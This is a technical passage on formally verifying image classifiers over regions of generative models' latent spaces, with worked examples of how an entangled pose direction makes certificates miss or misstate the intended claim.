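Even if a generator always produces the right pose, changing the pose may also change something else. Suppose 80% of the faces turned left in the training photographs are smiling, but only 20% of those turned right are. A conditional generator that learns its task perfectly reproduces these proportions, so 80% of the codes z must give a smile when c is "left" and 20% when c is "right". If we hold z fixed and change c from left to right, at least 80 − 20 = 60% of the codes lose their smile.

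One remedy is to collect data in which c is independent of everything else. A simulator makes this possible. Katz and colleagues, for example, sampled positions and headings uniformly. This is much harder with photographs of people, because pose and expression may already be correlated in the collection.

Even if the factor is independent of everything else in the training data, fixing z doesn't guarantee that the rest of the picture stays the same when the factor changes. Suppose half of the faces smile at each pose. A generator could produce a smile for z > 0 when the head faces left and for z < 0 when it faces right. Every code would then change expression as the head turns, but neither a conditional GAN's discriminator nor any other comparison with the labelled data could detect this, because the proportion of smiles is correct at both poses.

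How much this matters depends on the claim someone wants to prove. Serrano and Katz and their colleagues make claims about all the images at a given distance or position. If the proof covers the whole range of z, it includes smiling and unsmiling faces at both poses for either of my example generators, so it doesn't matter which code produces which face.

To verify a claim about one particular face at every pose, z must be fixed or kept within a narrow range, and the leakage then returns. No range of z can supply a combination that was missing from the training data. For example, if every left-facing person in the data smiled, varying z won't produce an unsmiling face turned left.

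### What the remaining code absorbs

The code z must account for whatever differs between two training images with the same label. For the taxiing aircraft, this is mostly the position along the runway, which determines whether the image shows a dash of the centre line or the gap between two dashes. For the braking car, it is everything in the scene except the distance.

Sometimes z also encodes the information in c. In a conditional VAE, the encoder receives the training image and could store the distance in z. The decoder could then reconstruct the image without the label c, and an interval for c would no longer control the distance. Serrano and colleagues found that they had to limit the encoder's capacity to prevent this. Their encoder has hidden layers of only eight and two units, so it can encode the width of a gap but little else.

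A GAN has no encoder that could do this. Its more familiar failure is that many codes give nearly the same image. Katz and colleagues also trained a simple generator directly against the discriminator, and it appeared to produce only views between the dashes, whatever the code. They noticed the collapse in the images, confirmed it with their nearest-image test, and used the other generator for the proofs.

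Even when z works as intended, the proof may cover only a small part of its range:

| Proof | Codes in training | Codes in the proof | Share of training codes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, Katz and colleagues | two numbers, uniform from −1 to 1 | −0.8 to 0.8 | 64% |
| Broken lane marking, Serrano and colleagues | one number, normally distributed | −0.1 to 0.1 | about 8% |
| Emergency braking, Cai and colleagues | four numbers, normally distributed | −0.01 to 0.01 | about 4 in a billion |

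The shares come from simple arithmetic, and the 8% assumes that the VAE's latent codes follow the usual standard normal distribution. The share of codes can differ from the share of images, because the image may change quickly in one part of the range and hardly at all in another.

The stated reason for the cut in the taxiing study is that codes near the edge of the range often produced images with visible artefacts, and that removing them did not noticeably worsen the match with the training images. The braking range is much harder to defend. Moving each number of z by at most 0.01 probably leaves the picture almost unchanged, in which case the proof covers little more than one scene at each distance. The complete result of Akinwande and colleagues for the greyscale system uses the same range. The theorem that the car stops safely from these 6,536 cells therefore covers only a very small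 part of what the generator can produce. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that wider ranges will need more scalable verifiers.

A wider range would still be hard to interpret because, as Akinwande and colleagues point out, a box of GAN noise corresponds to no clear range of conditions. Someone who proves a property for z between −0.8 and 0.8 cannot tell whether that range includes dusk. Akinwande and colleagues propose giving z a physical meaning too. For the colour braking system, they train a generator whose inputs are the car's state and the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees.

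The design of this network helps to keep the two apart. The state alone determines a stack of feature maps h, which contain the layout of the scene. The sun's altitude z then changes each map only through

(1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z),

where γ and β give one number per map, so z can brighten, dim or fade a whole map but cannot move anything within it. The same operation acts once more on the image itself. This suits a change in overall brightness. It seems less suited to a shadow that slides across the road as the sun sinks, which the network could only approximate by fading between a few fixed patterns.

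With this generator they proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes from 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 were still waiting for analysis. The proofs let the sun's altitude take any value at every time step, so they even cover a sun that jumps from noon to the horizon within a twentieth of a second. That is more than anyone needs, and it may make some true claims unprovable, but it does no harm to the claims that were proved. The result applies to a convolutional distance estimator that they substituted for the original one, and to simulated frames. No theorem connects the generator to a camera. (Explicit renderers and lighting sets learned from paired photographs are other ways to give the inputs a meaning.)

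### Face generators built around a 3D model

For faces, researchers have borrowed separate inputs for pose, expression and lighting from computer graphics. A 3D morphable face model, built from scans of many heads, describes a face with one group of numbers for its identity and another for its expression. A renderer adds the head pose and lighting. Changing the pose leaves the expression unchanged, but the rendered faces look artificial and usually lack hair and a background.

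DiscoFaceGAN, which Yu Deng and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a generator to produce realistic photographs that follow these groups of numbers. It has separate codes for identity, expression, illumination and pose, plus a noise code for everything else. Training adds two kinds of penalty to the usual GAN loss. The first penalises differences between the generated face and the rendered one in identity features, facial landmark positions and estimated lighting. The second compares two generated images whose codes differ in only one group, such as expression, and penalises changes in the properties that should have stayed the same.

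This second penalty directly addresses the problem of the fixed code. A generator that changed the smile as the head turned could satisfy the objective of an ordinary conditional GAN, but this penalty would raise its loss on every pair of inputs that differed only in pose.

ConfigNet, by Marek Kowalski and colleagues (also 2020), trains on real photographs together with synthetic faces for which the graphics software's settings are known. An additional adversarial loss encourages the codes for both kinds of image to follow the same distribution, so the settings can also control realistic images. GAN-Control, by Alon Shoshan and colleagues (2021), divides the latent code into parts and compares generated images using networks that measure properties such as identity, pose and expression. Training encourages images that share a part of the code to agree on the corresponding property, and images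 that don't to differ. A second stage trains the model to convert readable values, such as an angle in degrees, into the right part of the code.

A verifier could take an interval in the pose input of such a generator and hold the expression and lighting inputs fixed, which would come close to specifying one face at every pose up to 30 degrees. None of the verification studies described here does this; their generators produce small pictures of roads and runways. The penalties act on sampled images during training, so they reduce leakage on average but don't limit it for any particular face. They also do little to control properties that no network measures, such as the background, and subtracting a second attribute from a latent direction has the same weakness.

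## What has been certified along named latent directions?

The studies that certify face classifiers use ordinary autoencoders and GANs that have no separate inputs for pose or lighting. To show that a latent segment varies the attribute it is named for, they usually present a row of sample images, though a few experiments provide further evidence.

### Following a segment through the network

Mirman and colleagues built a verifier called ApproxLine. A linear layer maps a straight segment to another straight segment, so ApproxLine only needs to compute where the layer sends the two endpoints. In the earlier toy generator, where a bright patch slides between two pixels, the endpoints are the images (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). The margin x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 is 0.2 at both endpoints and therefore everywhere between them. Interval arithmetic had to cut the same segment into four pieces to prove the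 margin positive.

A ReLU can bend the segment where a coordinate crosses zero, so the verifier splits the segment at those points, and each piece maps to a straight segment. After several layers, the latent segment has become a chain of short ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur published this exact method in 2019 as ExactLine. It works well on classifiers, but a generator bends the segment so often that storing the chain can exhaust a GPU's memory.

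ApproxLine saves memory by replacing runs of short neighbouring segments with a box that contains them. This keeps the method sound but loosens its bounds.

Mirman and colleagues illustrate this with a chain through the points

(1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5), (3.5, 2),

whose four segments come from 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of the latent segment. The first and third segments cross zero in the first coordinate, so the ReLU splits each of them in half. This gives six segments, through the points

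(1, 2), (0, 2.5), (0, 3), (0, 3.5), (0, 4), (1, 4.5), (3.5, 2).

The verifier then replaces the first five by a box, with the first coordinate between 0 and 1 and the second between 2 and 4.5. The box has a weight of 60%. After the last layer the whole box lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, while the remaining segment contains a point with scores of 2.75 for the correct class and 3 for the other. So the classifier is right on at least 60% of the latent segment. (The verifier could raise this figure by working out how much of the remaining segment is on the correct side.)

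This second kind of result is useful when the classifier fails somewhere on the segment, because it guarantees limits on how much of the segment is affected. But the percentage is measured in latent units, not degrees. If the head turns through 25 of its 30 degrees in the last tenth of the segment, a classifier that is right on 90% of the segment may be right for only the first 5 degrees.

ApproxLine is fast and precise. Mirman and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of celebrity photographs with matching labels, asking what fraction of the segment between their latent codes keeps each label. The decoder and attribute detector together have nearly 100,000 neurons, and their images are 64 × 64 pixels. ApproxLine's upper and lower bounds on that fraction differed by less than 0.002 on average, and it took under 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of memory, random sampling often hit the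 60-second time limit, and a verifier that used convex sets finished fastest but proved nothing.

### Turned heads and an added moustache

For head orientation, they encoded one photograph and its mirror image, then certified the segment between the two codes. The network under test detects the 40 attributes labelled in the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs, such as "bald" and "young". None of these describes pose, so all 40 outputs should stay the same as the head turns. They repeated the test with four autoencoders and, in the worst case, proved this for 32 of the 40. The outputs for the other attributes change somewhere on the segment, so loose bounds don't explain the missing proofs.

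This leaves two explanations for the changes: the detector may misread turned heads, or the decoder may alter the face as it turns it. Mirman and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test a detector if the generator is trusted, a generator if the detector is trusted, or otherwise only whether the two agree. Nobody has shown that either can be trusted here.

Mirror images provide a pose range without labels. If a head faces 20 degrees left in a photograph, it faces 20 degrees right in the mirror image, so the latent segment between the two images should pass through every angle in between, as long as the decoder reproduces both ends. A frontal portrait gives a segment with almost no change in pose.

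But a mirror image reverses more than the head. The lighting, hair parting and background also switch sides, so the segment between the two codes has to change them along with the pose. Unless the photograph is nearly symmetric apart from the pose, this "orientation" segment is entangled even with a perfect decoder. The evidence that the images in between show a turning head is a strip of samples, with no measured angles.

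The moustache experiment uses a latent direction instead of a second photograph. To compute it from 80,000 training images, Mirman and colleagues subtracted the average code of faces without a moustache from the average code of faces with one, a method that Larsen and colleagues published in 2015. They then added up to twice this vector to the code of a single face. They proved that 30 of the detector's 40 attribute outputs, including "bald" and "young", stay the same along the resulting segment. The "no beard" output keeps its original value on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment.

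The detector's beard prediction flips on about 16.5% of the segment, and the verifier bounds this figure to within 0.006 percentage points. It is much less certain that the images there actually show a beard. The moustache direction is a difference between two averages, so it includes everything that is more common among people with moustaches, which may well include beards. The detector might also mistake a moustache for a beard. Someone would have to look at the images from that part of the segment to find out.

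The published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), renamed the verifier GenProve and described it as scaling to realistic networks. Scaling is easier for the percentages than for complete proofs. According to Hanspal and Lomuscio, GenProve fully proved 23.8% of the queries on a network with 64,000 activations. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) uses GCert to certify many kinds of image change as latent directions. GenProve is one of three verifiers in GCert's code, *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper*.

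### Leaving the generator out of the proof

Propagating a latent set through a large generator takes a lot of computation, and the bounds get looser at every layer. Bharadhwaj and colleagues avoid this in AuditAI by giving the classifier and the generator a shared latent space. An encoder e maps an image to a code. The generator can generate an image from that code, and a small classifier h, with five fully connected layers, computes its output from the same code. The complete classifier is f(x) = h(e(x)).

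The verifier starts with the code of a photograph, widens the pose coordinate to an interval of radius ε, keeps the other coordinates fixed, and computes bounds through h alone. The theorem is then

*For every z in B, h(z) satisfies P.*

G doesn't appear in it. The theorem covers every image whose code lies in the box,

{x : e(x) in B},

and this set differs from the set of images that G draws from the box. A generated image G(z) belongs to it only if the encoder, given that image, returns a code in the box. For example, take a box in which the pose coordinate runs from 1 to 3 and the hair coordinate is fixed at 0.5. If the encoder reads an image generated at (2, 0.5) as (2, 0.6), the proof doesn't cover that image.

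This has the advantage that the original photograph is always covered, however badly the generator reproduces it. A second photograph of the same person with the head turned is covered only if the encoder returns the same value as before in every coordinate except pose. A real camera and a trained encoder will rarely, if ever, produce an exact match in hundreds of coordinates. Even if the pose direction is perfectly disentangled, a box this thin will contain almost no second photographs, so applying the result to them also requires assuming that small differences in the other coordinates don't matter.

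Bharadhwaj and colleagues make the proofs much easier to obtain by adding a second penalty during training, besides the usual one for wrong answers. This penalty is computed from the worst scores that the bounds allow within the interval, so the classifier learns to be provable along the same coordinate that the verifier later tests.

### Eyeglasses, towers and chest X-rays

In the face experiment, the classifier predicts whether a person is wearing eyeglasses while pose or expression varies. The latent space comes from a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits. In a similar experiment with photographs of towers, the classifier predicts whether there is green vegetation on the tower while the clouds or brightness vary. Each number is a verified error, which is the fraction of test images for which the bounds fail to guarantee the correct answer over the whole interval.

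| Test | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face: pose | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Face: expression | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Tower: clouds | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Tower: brightness | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Each column comes from classifiers trained for that radius. Training once at ε = 1.0 and testing at the other radii gives almost the same results, with 0.39 for pose at ε = 1.5 and 0.51 at ε = 2.0.

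The results at the two smallest radii are good. Those on the right of the table are much weaker than they may seem, because if half of the test faces wear glasses, a classifier that ignores the image and always predicts "glasses" has a verified error of 0.5 at every radius.

It isn't clear how far a head turns within a radius of 1.0, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe as half of the nominal value of the code and don't convert to degrees. They found the pose and expression directions with existing methods, including SeFa and InterFaceGAN, but report no measurement of what else changes along them. Shen and Zhou found that a step along PGGAN's pose direction left the eyeglasses score almost unchanged on average. This is mildly encouraging, because a direction that added glasses would change the correct answer, but PGGAN is a different generator.

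For brightness, Bharadhwaj and colleagues ran something closer to an independent test by directly editing the pixels of tower photographs to vary the brightness. Of 1,000 images certified at ε = 0.5, they found 96 that an attacker could still cause to be misclassified by changing pixels. At ε = 1.5, they found 85 of 1,000. They conclude that the latent certificates hold under real pixel changes.

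CROWN-IBP, the bounding method used to count attacks, can prove that no attack exists, but a failed proof doesn't establish that there is one, so the true numbers may be lower. The paper also doesn't report how much brighter the edited images were, or whether an attack could change individual pixels or only the overall brightness. If it could change only the overall brightness, up to a tenth of the images with a brightness certificate could still fail when brightened. Testing pose the same way would require photographs of the same people at known angles.

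The other evidence comes from a study of chest X-rays, in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw pairs of real and generated X-rays and tried to pick the real one. The study collected 2,000 judgements for each radius ε. Workers did little better than guessing up to ε = 1.0, but were right more than 70% of the time at ε = 4.0 and above. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the largest radii out of the specification given to users. This is a sensible use of a human study, but the workers judged only realism, so a generated face that smiled as it turned could pass the same test.

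They also ran an existing pneumonia classifier, trained on real X-rays, on 1,000 generated images at each radius. It agreed with the intended diagnosis on 85% of the images at ε = 0.5 and 75% at ε = 2.0. Some of the disagreement must come from the classifier's own errors, but the drop suggests that wider intervals contain more images whose diagnosis has changed. A network proven to give a constant answer across the interval would be wrong on those images.

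### A photograph inside the published range

As described earlier, users of AuditAI check the pose coordinate of a new photograph against a single published range. If the pose coordinates of the training images have mean μ and standard deviation σ, this range is

[μ − ε − σ, μ + ε + σ].

The formula widens the range when the training poses are more spread out, even if no proof covers the space between them. Suppose half of the training faces have pose coordinate −4 and half have 4, and ε is 0.5. Then μ = 0 and σ = 4, so the published range is −4.5 to 4.5. The intervals cover only −4.5 to −3.5 and 3.5 to 4.5. A frontal face at 0 passes the check, but no interval contains it.

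Real pose coordinates probably have no such gap, but the earlier objection about the other coordinates still applies. Suppose a training photograph has pose 1 and hair 0, and its proof covers poses from 0.5 to 1.5 with hair fixed at 0. A new photograph with pose 1 and hair 3 passes the check on pose. If the classifier's score is 2 minus the hair coordinate, it is 2 for every code the proof covers but −1 for the new photograph, so the classifier's answer flips.

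The average also includes training images whose proof failed. The verified error in the pose test at ε = 1.0 was 0.20, so if the rate on the training images is similar, about one interval in five has no proof.

The user could fix this by encoding the new photograph and running the bounds around its own code, which takes little computation for five layers. This would prove that the answer for that photograph stays the same as the pose coordinate varies, but not that the answer is correct, because nobody has labelled the photograph.

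### The same faces with different verdicts

Hanspal and Lomuscio also leave the decoder out of the proof, but their method uses more of an existing classifier. They divide the classifier into early layers, which compute features, and later layers, which choose the class. An invertible encoding head maps the features to a latent code. To verify a latent set, they run the head backwards to get the corresponding features and pass these through the later layers.

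This deals with the earlier problem of a decoder that never learned to vary head pose. If the encoder gives two poses the same code, their features are also the same because the network head is invertible, so the classifier gives both the same answer. The encoder can still miss intended images in other ways.

They tested gender classifiers on 100 queries about flipped heads, each using the segment between the codes of two images. For comparison, they also joined a decoder to the complete classifier, as Mirman and colleagues do. These are the results for the smaller classifier:

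| What the latent segment passes through | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Mean time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder, then whole classifier | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder, then whole classifier | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet18 decoder, then whole classifier | 0 | 42 | 58 | no proofs |
| Inverted encoding head, then later layers (four versions) | 88–99 | 1–12 | 0 | 0.4–2.7 s |

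Hanspal and Lomuscio got similar results with a larger classifier and 128 × 128 images, proving 95 or 96 queries through the encoding head and 0 to 66 through a decoder. With a ResNet18 classifier, they proved 95 queries. They also proved 93 to 96 queries about rotated and rescaled traffic signs, and 92 to 94 about computer models of objects seen from different viewpoints.

The speed is impressive, but the variation in the results interests me more. Every row of the table concerns the same classifier and the same 100 queries, all called "head flip", yet the number of proofs ranges from 0 to 99. This is partly due to the limits of the verifier, which couldn't decide 58 queries with the largest decoder. But the number of refutations also varies, from 1 to 42, and each refutation is an actual failure that the verifier found in the set it was given. So the sets must differ in ways that affect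 the classifier. Blurry images probably account for some of the failures. The verifier could prove nothing for the decoder whose output was closest to real photographs.

When a proof fails, Hanspal and Lomuscio decode the failing code into an image and run the complete classifier on it, which shows some of the mismatch between codes and images. For faces, only 34% of these images fooled the classifier, compared with 85% for traffic signs and 70% for small pictures of clothing. A short search near each code raised the figures to 100%, 92% and 96% respectively, so real failures were usually close by. Successful proofs don't get an equivalent check, and the same mismatch could mean that a passing code decodes to an image that the classifier gets wrong.

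### Do the intermediate poses lie on the segment?

The best evidence in these studies about whether a latent direction matches its name comes from images whose true pose is known. For the signs, clothing and object models, Hanspal and Lomuscio can produce an image at any intermediate pose. They encode this image, measure the distance from its code to the line segment between the codes of the two extreme poses, and divide that distance by the square root of the number of latent dimensions. A small result means that the segment passes near the codes of the images it is supposed to represent.

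This addresses the dangerous case, in which the certified set omits intended images. Most distances were much smaller than in an untrained latent space, and they fell further when training encouraged the encoder and decoder to invert each other. The reported distances don't include faces, which would require photographs of the same person at several angles as the true intermediate images.

A segment has no thickness, so it misses an intermediate pose that lies even a small distance away. Widening the segment in every latent dimension would help but would make verification much harder. For the small latent balls mentioned earlier, the largest radius that Hanspal and Lomuscio could verify in a 32-dimensional space was 0.01, and only for fewer than 10% of queries. A corner of such a ball lies 0.01 × √32 from its centre, or 0.01 after the same division by √32. An intermediate pose at a scaled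 distance of 0.1 would look well placed on their scale, but it would be ten times as far away as that corner, so the widened segment would not cover it.

They also verified intervals along single dimensions, each trained to represent one change, such as rotation or shear. For many inputs, the classifier was provably correct along almost the entire range of these dimensions, but along much shorter intervals of the dimensions without this training. To check that the dimensions matched their names, they decoded images along each one and ran a transform detector, a separate network trained to recognise the intended change. The detector recognised the change less often in larger latent spaces, where it was harder to train for both distinct changes and good images.

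For an image with a known attribute, their measure of disentanglement divides the highest value among the other trained dimensions by the value of the dimension trained for that attribute. For continuous changes, it compares variances instead. The ratio is near 1 after ordinary training and low after training with labels, including for the face encoder, so the labels separate the named factors from one another. But the comparison covers only the trained dimensions, of which there were eight in the clothing and traffic-sign experiments. The ratio could stay low even if rotating a shirt also changed its colour, provided none of the eight dimensions represented colour.

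### Certificates for averaged classifiers

Another approach, randomised smoothing, averages the classifier's predictions over many random changes to the input instead of computing bounds. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applies this to directions in a GAN's latent space. It adds normally distributed random steps along chosen directions, generates an image for each, and averages the face recognition network's predictions. The amount of noise can differ between directions.

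For a single direction, the standard result guarantees the same answer for any step up to

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower limit on how often the winning answer comes up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 1 latent unit and p = 0.977, the guarantee reaches about 2 units. The method only has to run the networks, so it can handle generators that are far too large for a bounding method. In practice p comes from sampling, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. It also applies only to the averaged classifier. Someone who deploys the original network without the random steps has no certificate.

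In 2022, Momchil Peychev and colleagues used smoothing to certify individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive the same decision. This requirement is hard to specify for photographs, so they count images as similar to a photograph if their codes lie on a segment through the photograph's code, in a direction for a sensitive attribute such as skin tone. The direction is again a difference between average codes. Their generator, Glow, is an invertible network, so a photograph's code reproduces it exactly, unlike the codes in most of the other experiments here.

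The proof has two parts. A first network turns each image into a representation, and smoothing gives a radius within which the representation must stay as the attribute varies. A classifier then classifies the representation, and a second round of smoothing gives the distance it can move without changing the decision. If the radius is smaller than this distance, every image on the segment receives the same decision. Peychev and colleagues also train the first network to keep the representations along the segment close together, and report gains of up to 90% in certified fairness with little loss of accuracy.

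Fairness claims depend especially on whether the direction is named correctly. The theorem guarantees that the decision stays the same across altered versions of a photograph, whatever moving along the direction actually changes. Calling this equal treatment across skin tones assumes that the altered face shows how the same person would look with a different skin tone. But a direction computed as a difference of averages over celebrity photographs may also change make-up, hair or lighting. The certificate also doesn't compare two real people with different skin tones, because the second person's photograph will almost never lie on the first person's segment.

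## What happens to the claim when a direction changes several factors?

A certificate supports the named claim only if the certified set contains every intended image. If the set also contains unintended images, a good classifier can fail verification. An entangled direction can both leave out intended images and add unintended ones, as a small numerical example shows.

### A face that smiles as it turns

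Suppose only two things vary: the pose p, from 0 to 30 degrees, and the smile s, which is the change in expression from the starting face. At s = 0 the expression is the same as at the start, and negative values are closer to a frown. A network recognises the person correctly whenever its score is positive, and the score is

1 − 0.05p + 2s.

Turning the head lowers the score and smiling raises it, as might happen if the person was smiling in most of the training photographs.

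The intended set contains every pose from 0 to 30 degrees with s = 0. The latent direction, however, raises s by 0.02 for every degree of turn, so the score along it is

1 − 0.05p + 2(0.02p) = 1 − 0.01p.

Along this direction, the score falls from 1 to 0.7, and the verifier can easily prove that it stays positive. With the expression held fixed, the score is 1 − 0.05p, where p is the pose angle in degrees, so it reaches zero at 20 degrees and −0.5 at 30. The network therefore fails on every unsmiling face turned more than 20 degrees, even though it has a valid certificate that someone could describe as "robust to pose up to 30 degrees".

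The certified and intended sets share only the starting face. Logically, the certificate therefore supports the claim about pose no better than a test on that one image would.

A direction that leaks only slightly may still support the claim, because a tiny smile may hardly affect the score. At 30 degrees, the direction has added 0.6 of smile, which raises the score by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The certified score there is only 0.7, so removing the smile lowers it to −0.5. If the certified score had been above 1.2, the claim would have held at that pose. This argument requires knowing how much the direction leaks and how strongly the score responds to the leak, and a proof along a single direction provides neither.

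Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, measure how far a generated set is from containing a real image x̃, a changed version of a photograph x. They search the permitted latent codes for the generated image closest to x̃. If some image in the set is within a distance δ of x̃, the set has the "necessary subset" property for the pair (x, x̃), with error δ.

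For a generator trained on scenes photographed under different lighting, the reported error is 0.006. If this is a mean squared difference between pixel values from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square difference is about 0.08, or 20/255. The images may look well matched, but this difference is larger than 8/255, a pixel radius that a slight turn of the head already exceeds. A proof about the generated image therefore doesn't automatically apply to the corresponding real one. The test also needs a real photograph showing the change, which is hard to get for pose.

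### Adding a second coordinate

The missing faces can be brought in by widening the region. Suppose a second latent coordinate, u, changes only the smile, and let it vary by up to 0.6 either way. The smile is now s = 0.02p + u, and choosing u = −0.02p cancels the leak at any pose. The box therefore contains every unsmiling face from 0 to 30 degrees. The score becomes

1 − 0.01p + 2u,

which is lowest at p = 30 and u = −0.6. Its value there is −0.5, and the image is the unsmiling face at 30 degrees. The proof fails, as it should.

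If u varies by only 0.3, the lowest score in the box is 1 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.1, so verification succeeds. But this box contains unsmiling faces only up to 15 degrees, and the failures begin at 20. Someone who widened the region as a precaution, without measuring the leak, would have a certificate that covers more inputs, but the claim would still be false.

### False alarms

A different network might be less sensitive to pose, with the score

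1 − 0.02p + 2s.

For an unsmiling face, the score falls only to 0.4 at 30 degrees, so the claim about pose is true. But in the wide box, the verifier finds a violation at p = 0 and u = −0.6, where the score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. This point is a frontal face with a frown (s = −0.6), which the claim does not cover. Every violation in this box has a pose below 10 degrees and a smile below −0.4.

| Images verified | Unsmiling faces included | Lowest value of 1 − 0.05p + 2s | Lowest value of 1 − 0.02p + 2s |
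|---|---|---|---|
| Intended set (s = 0) | 0 to 30 degrees | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Latent direction alone | 0 degrees only | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Box with u up to 0.3 either way | 0 to 15 degrees | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Box with u up to 0.6 either way | 0 to 30 degrees | −0.5 | −0.2 |

So the wide box gives the same result for a network that fails on turned heads and one that doesn't. Looking at the counterexample helps only partly, because the pose-sensitive network also fails on the frowning frontal face, with a score of −0.2. A verifier normally stops at the first counterexample it finds. If that is the frown, and the user sets it aside as irrelevant, the user won't learn that the network also fails on the unsmiling face at 30 degrees.

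An entangled direction can also cause a false alarm without any widening. A network with the score 1 − 2s ignores pose, but along the original direction its score is 1 − 0.04p, which turns negative after 25 degrees. The result will look like a failure on turned heads, and an engineer may respond by collecting more photographs of turned heads, which would not fix the network's sensitivity to smiles.

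Yuan and colleagues aim for a region that contains all the intended images and no others, using a latent space in which each kind of change is independent of the rest. A claim about one named kind of change then depends entirely on that independence.

Another approach is to exclude images that would never occur. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) checked whether a classifier of handwritten digits was always highly confident when it answered 0 or 9. An ordinary verifier returned noise patterns as counterexamples. They then trained an invertible generator that also gives each image a probability density, and searched only images above a chosen density. The new counterexamples came from within the distribution of digits and showed actual weaknesses in the classifier.

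A density limit works well against noise, but it can keep images that the claim wasn't meant to cover. A frowning frontal face is an ordinary photograph, so the limit would probably keep it. The limit might also remove images that the claim needs. If nearly everyone in the training data smiles when turned, an unsmiling face at 30 degrees has a low density, and removing it could hide the failure in the example.

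Extra images can do harm even when the proof succeeds. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for text, where a verifier works on regions of vectors that represent sentences. In its example, a network must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model was given one such question to rephrase and returned a question about whether someone enjoys conversation. If the vector for this new sentence lies in the verified region, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

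The same problem arose with the chest X-rays, where the diagnosis seemed to change within the wider intervals. For text, Casadio and colleagues found that smaller regions were easier to verify but contained fewer sentences outside the training set. Shrinking a region until the proof succeeds is therefore a poor way to deal with false alarms.

### Restrictiveness and consistency

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) divides disentanglement into two properties, and the sentence about pose depends on both. Here, a is the latent coordinate meant for pose, and b is all the other coordinates. The definitions assume an oracle encoder, an ideal observer that can read the true value of every factor from an image.

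*Restrictiveness:* if b stays fixed, changing a leaves every factor except pose unchanged.

*Consistency:* if a stays fixed, changing b leaves the pose unchanged.

Formally, they draw codes at random, change one part of each, and require the average squared change in the relevant factors to be zero. For restrictiveness this is

E ‖other factors of G(a, b) − other factors of G(a′, b)‖² = 0,

and for consistency it is

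E ‖pose of G(a, b) − pose of G(a, b′)‖² = 0.

Restrictiveness corresponds to the words "only pose changes". Consistency corresponds to "up to 30 degrees for every face", because it ensures that a given value of *a* produces the same angle whoever is in the picture.

Neither property implies the other. The generator in the worked example has

pose = a, smile = 0.02a + b.

It is consistent, because b never affects the pose, so an interval from 0 to 30 for a means 0 to 30 degrees for everyone. It isn't restrictive, because a also changes the smile. Now compare a generator with

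pose = a + 5b, smile = b.

Here a changes only the pose, so it is restrictive. But for a face with b = −1, the interval from 0 to 30 covers poses from −5 to 25 degrees and leaves out the last 5 degrees of the claim.

Calibrating each face separately can repair a failure of consistency but not a failure of restrictiveness, where the angles are already right and the problem is that the faces also smile.

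Shu and colleagues also show that a coordinate is consistent with its factor exactly when the remaining coordinates are restricted to the remaining factors. In the smiling example, b changes the smile but not the pose, so adding b to the box as the coordinate u could cancel the leak without changing the angles.

Even together, the two properties don't guarantee that the generated images cover the full range of poses. A generator that draws the same frontal portrait for every latent code satisfies both, because its output never changes. Shu and colleagues rule out such a generator by also requiring the generated images to have the same distribution as the real ones. That requirement applies to the latent space as a whole, so it is still necessary to check which poses a particular latent box contains.

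Real generators satisfy the definitions only approximately, so Shu and colleagues score them from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared unwanted change to the average squared difference between two random samples. A restrictiveness score of 0.96 therefore still allows a root-mean-square change of √0.04, or 20% of the usual difference between samples. The score is also an average, so the unwanted change for one particular face could be much larger.

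The distinction is easy to overlook because the two properties tend to occur together. Across 864 generators trained on simple rendered shapes, Shu and colleagues found a strong correlation between the scores for the two properties, although each generator's training had targeted only one property for one factor. They suspect this correlation has led many researchers to believe that labels for a factor are enough to disentangle it, when such labels guarantee only consistency. Someone who checks that "30 degrees" looks like 30 degrees on many faces has tested consistency, but may assume that the expression stays fixed too.

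### A guaranteed interval for each latent factor

*Semantic uncertainty intervals for disentangled latent spaces* (Sankaranarayanan, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2022) offers a guarantee that might seem to fill this gap. Its three-step method takes a damaged photograph, such as a blurred or partly masked face, and gives an interval for each latent factor, such as smile, glasses or hair colour.

1. Train an encoder to look at the damaged image and predict a best guess, a lower limit and an upper limit for each coordinate.
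2. Test these intervals on images that the generator drew from known codes, then stretch them all by a common factor until they contain enough of the true values.
3. For a new image, set one coordinate at a time to the ends of its interval and generate the two pictures, so that a person can see the range.

The intervals are guaranteed to contain at least a fraction 1 − α of the true coordinates, on average over new images. An unrepresentative calibration sample can break this guarantee, but only with probability δ. Most of the experiments set both α and δ to 0.1.

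Together the intervals form a latent box that could be given to a verifier, but the box may miss the true code because the guarantee concerns only the fraction of coordinates that fall inside their intervals. Suppose exactly one of ten coordinates falls outside its interval every time. The average coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but the box never contains the true code, so a proof over the box might never cover the undamaged photograph.

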